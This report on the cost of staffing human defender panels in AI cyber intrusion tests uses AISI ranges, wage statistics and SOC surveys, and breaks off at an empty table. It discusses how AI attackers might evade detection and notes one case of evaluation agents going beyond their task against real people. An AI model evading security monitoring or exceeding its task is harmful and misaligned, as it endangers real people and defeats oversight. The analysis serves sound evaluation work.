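# Cost and staffing of human defender panels in AI intrusion tests

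## What a defender panel does and what each trial uses up

In an AI intrusion test, an AI model attacks a computer network that the tester has built for the purpose. The tester gives the model a starting point, such as one machine connected to the network, and a goal, such as a protected file or an administrator's password, and leaves it to work alone. One attempt by one model in one copy of the network is a trial (or run). AI companies, government institutes and academic groups hold these tests to find out how much damage a criminal or a hostile state could do with a model. They want to know early, so outside evaluators often test a model during pre-release access, the period before it is public.

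The network is a cyber range, an isolated set of virtual machines (software imitations of computers, many of which can share one physical server) where people also practise attack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes its ranges as "controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems". The capture-the-flag challenge is an older, simpler test in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of these challenges. A range can include human defenders, but Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that even AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, had automated protection but nobody monitoring it.

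In an AI intrusion test, a defender panel is the group of people who watch and protect the test network while the model attacks it. In the terms used for security exercises, the model is the red team, which attacks, and the panel is the blue team, which defends.

### From alert to containment

A defender panel does the work of a security operations centre (SOC) on a small scale and for a short time. A SOC is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assumes that some attacks will get past security controls, and it sees the SOC's role as limiting the damage from them (its guidance is summarised in UKAuthority's *NCSC updates guidance on security operations centres*).

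The work starts with logs, the records that computers keep of logins, programs started and connections made. NCSC's *SOC or not* describes the usual central tool, a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects the logs, compares them with one another and with a set of rules, and issues alerts. Harmless activity can also match a suspicious pattern and trigger an alert, and often does. An analyst therefore performs triage, which CREST's *SOC Critical Function Guide* (2022) defines as analysing and prioritising alerts. The alerts that remain after triage are investigated to determine how serious they are and how they could affect the organisation. The last step is containment. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* lists blocking traffic, quarantining a suspicious process and revoking a user's access as examples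 of response actions that AI can help automate.

Suppose an AI attacker finds a password and uses it to log in to a file server. The SIEM raises an alert. Ten minutes later, an analyst picks the alert out of a queue of forty, sees that the login came from a machine in the wrong department, and disables the account. The attacker loses that access, and the analyst now knows to look for it. On a network without defenders, the same password would keep working until the trial ended.

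### Why a reacting network gives a different result

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) call a network without defenders a static range. Its state changes only in response to the attacker's actions, which makes the exercise "a puzzle with a fixed solution". They ran an AI attacker through the same networks both alone and against AI agents that hardened the machines, watched for intruders and responded. On two test networks, of 6 and 30 hosts, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none once the best defensive arrangement was in place. In a military intelligence scenario, it went from taking 16 hosts to taking none. The defence was less effective on a corporate network, where the attacker moved at a third of its former speed and took 45% fewer hosts.

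These defenders were software, and most of the authors work for a security company or a range vendor, both of which have an interest in the idea. The defenders hardened machines as well as reacting to attacks, so some of the fall may come from the hardening. Still, the design is right for the question because the network stays the same and only the defence changes.

In one of their cases, however, a smaller model took over the defence of the corporate network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had and cleaned up malware that the larger one had ignored, but it never replaced the network's credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defence. Even a quick defender therefore doesn't guarantee a different result, and a panel's skill needs to be reported along with its size.

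AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that models in its undefended ranges are not penalized for setting off alerts. The tests therefore don't distinguish a stealthy attack from a clumsy one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of AI attackers, found that current systems "leave warning signals under defensive pressure". It is not yet known whether a person would pick those signals out of the queue in time to act on them, but a panel can test this. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker must "avoid or outpace" a security team, and a trial without a team on the network can't measure whether a model would do either.

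### Four places to find defenders

Professional analysts do this work either in their own organisation's SOC or at a managed provider that sells monitoring to others. An evaluator can hire individuals for a few days or try to buy a shift from a provider. Analysts take part for the money, or because their employer wants them to practise against an AI attacker. They are also in demand elsewhere. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit MITRE, describes staffing as one of a SOC's biggest challenges and the supply of professionals as too small.

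Military exercise participants are serving personnel, reservists and civilian specialists whom a government already pays. They gather for scheduled exercises such as NATO's Locked Shields to practice defending a network under attack, so an evaluator would have to bring the model to the exercise.

Volunteers give up evenings and weekends out of curiosity, for a prize or for standing among their peers. Many have security jobs, but their employers are not part of the arrangement. The hacking-contest company Hack The Box drew 403 human teams to an AI-against-human event in April 2025, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Those teams were attacking, though, and it is hard to say how many would volunteer to read logs.

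Student teams come from universities and colleges, usually with a lecturer or coach in charge. The students are not employed as defenders. They take part for course credit, competition results and something to show a future employer, and their availability depends on the academic timetable.

The pools overlap at the edges: a reservist may be a bank's SOC analyst from Monday to Friday.

### The cost of one trial

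Whoever the defenders are, the same sum gives the cost of a trial:

full cost of one trial = (range building + recruitment + training) ÷ number of trials + defenders on shift × hours × loaded hourly cost + exercise control and scoring + model usage

The terms mean the following.

- *Range building* is the work of designing the network, installing it and checking that it behaves. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An evaluator can also buy: SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios.
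- *Recruitment* covers finding defenders, vetting them, contracting with them and fitting them into a schedule. Vetting weighs more when the model is still secret.
- *Training* is the time defenders need to learn this network and its tools before the first trial. A working SOC builds up its knowledge of its own systems and users over years, and a panel has perhaps a day or two.
- *Number of trials* counts the trials that share one range and one panel.
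- *Defenders on shift × hours* gives defender-hours, one defender-hour being one person defending for one hour.
- *Loaded hourly cost* is the wage plus benefits and overheads, divided by hours worked. It is always higher than the hourly wage, by a margin that wage statistics make it possible to estimate.
- *Exercise control and scoring* pays for the staff who run the exercise, enforce its rules and decide who achieved what, often under the name of white cell or white team. Rules matter because defenders could stop any attack by switching the network off.
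- *Model usage* is the computing bill for the AI attacker. For Zero Energy, Zorz gives a median of $168 a run for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

The terms inside the brackets are set-up costs shared across all trials, so doubling the number of trials halves the set-up cost per trial. The costs after the brackets recur with every trial, though a long booking may bring a discount and software may take over some of the scoring.

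Human defenders remember earlier trials, which limits how much an evaluator can save by reusing the same set-up. An AI model can start every trial with no memory of the last one, but after several attacks on the same network, the defenders know where the weak server is and what the model tends to do first. Later trials then begin to measure a better-prepared panel, so the evaluator must change the network or the people and repeat part of the set-up.

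SpecterOps offers to run many ranges at once, which adds little to machine costs, but two simultaneous trials still need two panels, or one panel splitting its attention between them.

Of the things that determine a panel's cost, evaluators have the least control over hours. The median Zero Energy run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6. Keeping four people on watch throughout would take about 62 defender-hours for the first model and 170 for the second. With eight-hour shifts, the 15.4-hour run needs eight people to fill four seats, some of them at night. A good defence can make a trial even longer, since the defenders in the corporate scenario of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues slowed their attacker threefold. A time limit caps the cost, and the same researchers stopped some of their trials at 60 minutes, but it also lets a panel win just by stalling.

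### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented round numbers. An evaluator spends $60,000 on a range, $10,000 on recruitment and $10,000 on training, for a total of $80,000 before the first trial. Each trial has four defenders on shift for 10 hours at a loaded cost of $100 an hour, or 40 defender-hours and $4,000. Exercise control and scoring add $1,000, and model usage adds $200.

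| Trials | Set-up cost per trial | Cost of the next trial | Full cost per trial | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80,000 | $5,200 | $85,200 | $85,200 |
| 10 | $8,000 | $5,200 | $13,200 | $132,000 |
| 40 | $2,000 | $5,200 | $7,200 | $288,000 |
| 80 | $1,000 | $5,200 | $6,200 | $496,000 |

The third column is the marginal cost, which is what one more trial adds to the bill. The fourth is the full cost, which is the marginal cost plus a share of the set-up. An evaluator deciding whether to build a defended range should look at the full cost. Once the range exists and the panel knows it, an evaluator deciding whether to test one more model should look at the marginal cost, which excludes the $80,000 set-up.

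The full cost per trial falls towards $5,200 as more trials are run, but never drops below it. If software does the scoring and nobody defends, that minimum is $200, the cost of model usage for one more trial.

That gap matters because a single trial is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's undefended ranges in 3 of 10 attempts. If three in ten is its true rate, an evaluator who ran only two trials would see two failures about half the time. AISI can repeat undefended runs freely, and it used 122 of them in one comparison of seven models on two ranges. With the invented panel on watch throughout, those runs would have taken 4,880 defender-hours and cost $488,000 at the invented rate.

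If the four defenders are soldiers whom the evaluator doesn't pay, the evaluator's marginal cost drops to $1,200. The trial still uses up 40 defender-hours, though, and their opportunity cost is the value of the work the defenders would otherwise have done. If they would have been guarding a real military network, and that work is worth $100 an hour, their unit bears the other $4,000. If they would have spent the day in an exercise against human attackers anyway, the loss is only how much more that practice is worth than practice against an AI model, which might be very little.

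A fee can also understate the real cost. Four professional analysts may accept a total of $4,000 for a day's work, while their manager would put a much higher price on the risk of leaving the SOC understaffed. The manager then either refuses to release them or asks for more money, which raises the loaded hourly cost in the formula.

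## AI intrusion tests run without human defenders

AISI has run its published ranges without a panel of human defenders. The results show how long AI attacks last, what they cost, and how often an evaluator can repeat them when no defenders have to be on shift.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. To finish it, a model must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated in April 2026 that a human expert would need 20 hours, while its research paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimates 14 hours. These estimates are evidently rough, and a model can take a quite different amount of time.

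The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each had a limited budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run, on a larger budget, completed 22 steps. Those 22 steps would take an expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours, so the last ten would take about eight. The hardest work therefore comes late, when a security team would already have had several hours to notice the intruder.

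In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, as many as the best run in the earlier paper. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to get further with more than 100 million. In a test with human defenders, a larger token budget would also require them to stay on watch for longer.

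Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but the most recent models in the paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of them, and none completed more than three. Mythos Preview also failed in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which became the first to finish both ranges.

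| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
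| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts per model is a modest sample, but the sample sizes AISI gave for its April chart of The Last Ones total about 105 runs by nine models.

In the same April post, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that looks for malicious behaviour) and real-time incident response. In July, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties. Zero Energy then supplied the tooling, but no defenders.

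### Zero Energy

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, which has a planted chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find, it has "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped to review the security architecture and found no complete route to the goal, Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports.

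Zorz describes three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing users, passwords and permissions. A forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an intruder who controls one forest doesn't automatically control the others. Staff use single sign-on, administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines have endpoint protection.

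Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes many hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no login for any of the domains. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its objective, which was to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator. A password hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an intruder with this one can take control of the domain's Windows systems.

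GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed in every attempt. The successful models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168 at public prices. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. At GPT-6.2 Astra's speed and price, a run of The Last Ones that used its whole budget of 100 million tokens would take about 21 hours and cost about $230, though other models run at other speeds and prices.

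Multiplying the medians by the number of completed runs gives a total of about $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $4,700 for GPT-6 Astra. Building the range must have cost far more, so most of the money in an undefended test goes into the range. At the invented rate of $100 an hour used earlier, one person working full-time for five months would cost around $80,000, and the job surely took more than one person.

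Repeated runs are useful even when a model succeeds in all of them. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is *p*¹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.78. A model that fails one time in five could therefore still get a perfect score over 12 runs.

Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, which is 96 hours at most. Those 12 runs lasted at least 124 hours in total, since half took at least the median time and the rest took at least 5.3 hours each. AISI must therefore have run several copies of the network at once, which is easy with virtual machines.

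A panel could not have kept up so easily. Four defenders watching every run would have spent about 740 defender-hours on GPT-6.2 Astra alone. Fitting those into 96 hours means having about eight people on duty at every moment, or 24 people working eight-hour shifts for four days in a row. (The 11 GPT-6 Astra runs would have taken another 1,870 defender-hours or so. Wage and staffing statistics, in the next section, put a price on them.)

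### What an unwatched network leaves unknown

Zero Energy's endpoint protection could stop or report suspicious activity on a single machine. However, there was no security operations center (SOC) to connect such a report with a strange login elsewhere, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. The attacker could fail in easily detected ways, wait and try again for two days.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Diario TI adds his view that such attacks would be detectable.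 Detection helps only if defenders react in time, and nobody has measured whether they would on this range.

AISI's technical report lists several other differences from a real company, some of which directly affect what defenders would have seen. The network had no real users, so it lacked everyday activity, such as mistyped passwords and odd downloads, that can hide an intruder. It had no cloud services. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The Windows patches dated from before September 2026.

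A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the range and reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines on the range's outer edge, though they still had no passwords. They therefore skipped a stage of the attack in which a SOC might have caught them, and the median of 15.4 hours leaves out the time that stage would have taken. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

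Other conditions probably held the models back. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A better software framework, a larger budget or human steering could all improve the models' results. But because the range had no defenders, the same results may overstate the models' chance of success against a company with a good SOC, even if they understate the models' technical skill.

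On 5 November, five days before the GPT-6.2 Astra test began, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network to offer OpenAI's security tools to its customers. This gave SpecterOps, which helped build the test, a potential conflict of interest. However, the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and the NCSC's review are both evidence that the range was not too easy.

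AISI does monitor its tests, but to protect the world outside the test range from the model. In August it reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, by 1 October, had tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. A defender panel protects the simulated company inside the range, and it has to let an attack continue long enough to learn something from it. An evaluator who adds a panel would still need the safety monitoring, and Zero Energy also ran with the internet off.

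### AI agents as defenders

The most direct substitute for a human panel is a second AI model that monitors the same network and can change it. This removes the costs of recruitment, vetting and shift work. Copies of the model can defend multiple ranges at once, at any hour, and unlike a human panel, each copy can start a trial with no memory of the previous one.

The main extra cost of an AI defender is its model usage. If the defender used as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its median attack, at the same price, model usage would rise from $168 to $336 a trial. Even several times that amount would be cheap compared with 62 hours of human work.

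In October 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, a study of 23 two-team contests between AI agents. Each team had to fix the weaknesses in its own machine while attacking the other team's. The researchers wanted to know whether AI is better at attacking or defending, and the answer depended on what they counted as a successful defence.

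Defenders patched a weakness in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3%. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0193, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a hundred tries). However, a patch can remove a weakness by breaking the web server. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when the service also had to stay available, and to 15.2% (7 of 46, with two teams in each of 23 contests) when they also had to prevent every intrusion. Defence did not differ significantly from attack on either of these stricter measures.

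An intrusion test that scores defenders on blocking and ignores availability will reward them, human or not, even when their blocking seriously harms the company. The contests are a poor match for a security operations center (SOC), though, because most of the defenders' work was repair. Patching a server before anyone gets in is a different task from finding an intruder already inside, which is what a SOC analyst does.

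*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the June 2026 study described earlier, comes closer, since its agents also watched for intruders and responded to them. It ran 20 experiments across four networks, or about five per network, and also varied the defenses, so few combinations can have had many repeats. By comparison, AISI gave each leading model ten runs on one unchanged network. A difference between all flags and none is hard to attribute to luck, but the 45% reduction on the corporate network could change considerably with another ten runs.

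Both studies involve a commercial interest. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which develops the agent framework used in the October contests, and the October paper's abstract ends by urging defenders to adopt open-source frameworks of this kind. In a later promotional article, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, the company calls dynamic ranges "the only viable mechanism" for keeping national defence algorithms from going blind. It also claims that static environments "severely underestimate real-world risk". This seems inconsistent with its own experiments, in which an attacker did better on a static network than on a defended one. A static range can hide a model's inability to cope with defenders, which would lead an evaluator to overestimate the risk.

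One drawback of replacing the human panel with software is that every result then depends on the defending model as much as on the attacking one. The smaller defending model that locked itself out of the corporate network is an example. If evaluators upgrade the defender each year, they can no longer tell whether a new attacker is weaker or facing better opposition. If they keep the old defender, results stay comparable, but the defence gradually becomes unlike anything a company would use.

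Tests that use AI defenders also lose the behavior of human analysts, and the effect of that loss is harder to measure. Human analysts get tired, misread alerts and assume that a strange login belongs to a colleague working late, but they also call the colleague to check. A defending model makes different mistakes, perhaps ones that an attacking model from the same developer would tend to anticipate. An evaluator can't know whether AI defenders are harder or easier to beat than people without running the same attack against both, so some human trials would still be needed, at least to calibrate the AI defenders.

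### Scoring from alerts

An evaluator can also run the test without human defenders and count the alerts that the network's security tools raise during the run, or those produced by applying detection rules to the records afterwards. Both methods add almost no cost per trial, and 12 parallel runs are no harder to score than one.

How the evaluator scores alerts matters more than how many there are. Suppose a model sets off its first serious alert in hour three and reaches its goal in hour fifteen. Under one possible rule, the evaluator ends the trial at the alert and records a failure. This assumes that someone in the security operations centre (SOC) always reads the alert at once, believes it and cuts off the right machine. AISI's earlier practice of attaching no penalty to alerts is equivalent to assuming there is no SOC. Reporting both results gives a range of outcomes within which many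 real teams would fall.

Results against human defenders could fall outside this range. An experienced analyst may investigate where no alert has appeared, and so outperform the supposedly perfect SOC. The attacker's behaviour can also change. A model that knows alerts count against it may slow down and choose quieter methods, while one with no reason to hide will leave traces that a careful attacker would avoid. An evaluator who wants to measure stealth therefore has to tell the model about the penalty before the run. Applying the penalty only afterwards measures how noisy the model is when it isn't trying to avoid detection.

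A test without human defenders also leaves out the queue of alerts a defender would have to work through. Zero Energy had no real users, so nearly every alert would have pointed to the attacker. In a working company, the same alert might sit behind thirty-nine harmless ones. An evaluator could fill the logs with artificial user activity, which adds to the cost of building the range but needs to be done only once. The evaluator would still have to guess how quickly a person gets through the queue.

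### Reading recorded logs

Recording the attack for later review keeps more of the human work. The model attacks an undefended network, and an analyst or another AI model later searches the network's logs for the intrusion. An analyst can read during office hours and skip the stretches when nothing happened. If one person needed two working days for a 15.4-hour run, the review would take 16 defender-hours instead of the 62 that four people would spend watching it live. The two days are a guess, but the review would still save time unless it took nearly four times that long.

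Recording an attack also makes it easier to schedule defenders. The attack has to take place while the evaluator has access to the model, but defenders can review the recording weeks later. Several analysts can study the same attack without knowing one another's answers, so the evaluator can compare them on identical evidence. In live trials, two panels never face quite the same attack, because the attacker reacts to what each panel does.

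In July 2025, Wu, Velazco and colleagues published ExCyTIn-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well AI models investigate cyberattacks using logs. They staged eight multi-step attacks in a Microsoft cloud environment set up for the purpose, collected the logs in 57 tables, and generated 589 questions about what had happened. Models had to search the tables to answer each question, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.249, and the best scored 0.368.

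The models tested were from mid-2025, and current ones probably do better. The test was also easier than a SOC's job in one respect, because each question came with some background about the incident, whereas an analyst often starts without knowing that there has been one. Still, an evaluator who wants to use a model to read logs should first check it on recordings where the answers are known. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether an intrusion was missed because the attacker was stealthy or because the model read the logs poorly.

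An AI reader uses no defender-hours, and it can query the logs for particular accounts or machines instead of reading every line. Its cost rises with the amount of material it reads and the number of times the evaluator repeats the search. Repeating the search is worthwhile because a model may find the intruder on one attempt and miss it on the next.

The serious drawback of using a recorded log is that the analyst can't evict the attacker. Suppose an analyst reading the log in order spots the stolen account at hour four and would have needed two more hours to confirm the intrusion and disable the account. In a median GPT-6.2 Astra run, the attacker still had more than nine hours to go at hour six, so the analyst would have had a real chance of stopping it. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so the same analyst would have been too late.

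Researchers can use a recording to judge whether an alarm would have come in time, but not whether the attack would have failed. If a defender would have stepped in at hour six, the rest of the recording shows an attack that nobody interrupted. Faced with a defender, the model might have switched to a second account, planted another way in before it was discovered, or given up. The analyst might also have disabled the wrong account and halted the research department's work, and the recording would not show that disruption.

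An analyst who knows that a recording comes from an AI intrusion test expects an intruder and will treat a strange login with more suspicion than an analyst halfway through an ordinary night shift. Mixing in recordings without any attack helps, because the analyst then has to decide whether there is anything to find, and the evaluator can count false alarms. Paying analysts to read the extra recordings uses up some of the money saved by running the test without live defenders.

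## Professional analysts: the price of a trial from wage and staffing statistics

None of the tests described so far used human defenders, so none recorded what they would cost. AISI could price Zero Energy's attacker to the dollar because it ran on metered tokens. An evaluator has to estimate what a human panel would have cost from analysts' wages, what employers pay on top of those wages, and how SOCs staff their shifts. The estimate is rough, but it is good enough to compare with a median model bill of $168.

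### The hourly rate

The median information security analyst in the United States earned $129,180 in May 2025, or $62.11 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. The hourly figure is the annual wage divided by 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours), so it counts holidays and sick days as paid hours. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $75,090 and the highest-paid tenth more than $199,850.

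Part of that spread comes from the breadth of the occupation. The bureau's list of duties includes monitoring networks and investigating breaches, which is SOC work, but also maintaining firewalls, writing security standards and planning for disaster recovery. A junior analyst who reads alerts at night may well earn less than the median, and an experienced incident responder may well earn more. The wage survey also leaves out the self-employed, whom an evaluator could most easily hire for a few days.

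In June 2026, benefits made up 31.5% of the cost of a full-time worker in American private industry and wages the other 68.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). The cost of an hour's work is therefore the wage divided by 0.685:

$62.11 ÷ 0.685 = $90.67, or about $91

The 31.5% is a share of the total cost, not of the wage, so adding 31.5% to the wage gives a figure that is too low ($82). The $91 already covers holidays and sick days, because paid leave is one of the benefits (8.1% of the total).

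The choice of benefit share makes little difference to the hourly cost, except for state and local governments. Across all private industry, including part-time workers, the share was 30.0%, which gives $89 an hour. For the information sector, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 35.6% for December 2025, which gives $96. The Bureau's *Table 2. Civilian workers by occupational and industry group* lists professional occupations separately, and these may represent security analysts better than an average over all workers. Their share was 31.9% in June 2024, which again gives $91. In state and local governments the share was 38.8%, so a public evaluator with similar benefits would pay about $101.

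The $91 leaves out overheads such as offices, software licences and managers. An evaluator that puts its own staff on watch pays for those anyway, so $91 is close to the marginal cost of an hour. The $100 rate in the earlier invented example would allow about $9 an hour for overheads.

Outside analysts cost more than employees because a provider's price has to cover the hours it can't sell, its offices and sales staff, and its profit. If a provider bills 70% of an analyst's working hours, the $91 employee rate becomes $130. Overheads of 25% raise it to about $162, and a 10% profit to about $179. All three percentages are assumptions, and a real quotation should replace them once an evaluator has one. The calculations below use a contract rate of $180, about twice the employee rate.

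### Nearly five people behind every seat

A week has 168 hours and a full-time analyst works 40 of them, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people if nobody takes a holiday or falls ill. American employers pay full-time workers $4.40 in paid leave for every $36.97 in wages, so staff are away for about 12 hours for every 100 they work. Covering those absences raises the number to 4.2 × 1.12, or about 4.7 people per seat. Training days and unfilled vacancies push it closer to five.

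At $91 an hour, a permanently occupied seat costs about $795,000 a year. Three such seats cost $2.4 million and take 14 people.

Many companies don't have 14 people in their SOC. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), from the American security training company SANS Institute, gives 10 full-time staff as the most common answer to how many people it takes to run a SOC. (The survey's summary has "2–10 people", so ten may be the top of a range.) In the same survey, 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Ten people could keep two seats occupied at all hours if they did nothing else, but Crowley expects them to cover incident response, threat intelligence and engineering too.

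Outsourcing explains part of this. Of 438 respondents who described how their organisation handles security monitoring, 38 said it outsourced the work entirely and 130 said it shared the work with a provider, 38% in total. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, adds that companies often hand monitoring to a third party outside office hours, or use one for the first look at alerts. Large organisations can also "follow the sun", with teams in different time zones working normal hours. Some SOCs presumably also count an analyst on call overnight as cover.

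The survey is a decent guide to how SOCs work, but it did not sample them randomly. The 2026 edition had 444 respondents. According to the SANS Institute, SOC analysts were the largest group, with 86, so most answers came from people in other jobs. Security vendors sponsored both editions.

The staffing figures suggest that a panel with three alert people on watch at 3 a.m. would be better staffed than many real SOCs. To test how a model would fare against an ordinary company, an evaluator might put three people on duty from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and one person outside those hours. A 15.4-hour attack, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would then use 31.4 defender-hours if it began at 9 a.m., at a cost of about $2,900. If it began at 5 p.m., it would end before the next day shift began and use only 15.4 defender-hours, which would cost about $1,400.

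The evening attack is cheaper to test and probably easier for the model to win. An intruder who can choose the hour would presumably attack in the evening. When staffing varies by hour, the starting time affects both the cost and the result, so an evaluator has to report it along with the size of the panel.

### Three defenders on Zero Energy

The main example keeps three defenders on watch throughout, which is about the smallest panel that lets one person work through the alerts while another investigates and a third changes passwords or disconnects machines. A member of the evaluator's staff handles exercise control and is charged at the employee rate. The run lengths and model costs are the Zero Energy medians that Zorz reported.

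| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median run | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Defender-hours | 46 | 128 |
| Three defenders, employee rate ($91) | $4,200 | $11,600 |
| Three defenders, contract rate ($180) | $8,300 | $23,000 |
| Exercise control, one person | $1,400 | $3,900 |
| Model usage | $168 | $429 |
| One trial with the evaluator's own analysts | $5,800 | $15,900 |
| One trial with outside analysts | $9,900 | $27,300 |

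The defenders cost 25 to 27 times as much as either model at the employee rate and 50 to 54 times as much at the contract rate. The ratios for the two models are similar because each costs between $10 and $11 an hour to run. An hour of one analyst's time costs more than eight hours of either model.

The price of the model therefore has little effect on the cost of a defended trial. If GPT-6.2 Astra were free, the $5,800 trial would cost 3% less. The model's speed has a much larger effect, since moving from GPT-6 Astra to its faster successor saves about $7,400 in defenders' time, along with $261 in model usage.

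These prices are based on American wages. British security salaries are generally lower, so AISI would probably pay less to have its own staff keep watch. Even if pay were a third lower, three defenders would cost about $2,800 for the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, or 17 times the cost of the model.

If defenders work eight-hour shifts, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run takes six people and 48 paid hours instead of 46. GPT-6 Astra's median run fills six shifts. Nine people could cover them by working two shifts each, for 144 paid hours instead of 128, which brings the cost of the defenders to about $13,100.

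Night pay would add about 5% to the bill for three defenders. A GPT-6 Astra run that started at 8 a.m. on a Monday would end at about 2:30 a.m. on Wednesday, with 12.6 of its hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A supplement of a quarter of the wage for those hours would come to roughly $600. Finding nine people willing to work these hours would be harder than paying the supplement.

Not knowing when a trial will end adds more to its cost than night work does, because the evaluator has to book the defenders before knowing how long the attack will last. Suppose it books three seats for 48 hours and the model finishes in 15.4 hours. If the contract guarantees the booked hours, the evaluator pays $13,100 for $4,200 worth of monitoring. It could immediately start another trial with the same defenders, or pay later shifts a smaller standby fee.

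Training adds to the cost. One day of training for the six defenders is 48 hours of work at $91 an hour, or about $4,400, which is slightly more than they cost during the median GPT-6.2 Astra run. An evaluator that runs only one trial with a new panel would therefore spend more on training than on the defense itself.

### Run length, panel size and pay

A 10% increase in any one of the number of people on watch, the hours or the hourly rate raises the defenders' bill by 10%, but some of these could plausibly vary more than others. The next table starts from the $4,200 case (three of the evaluator's own analysts for a 15.4-hour run) and changes one input at a time.

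| What changes | Low case | High case | Defenders' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
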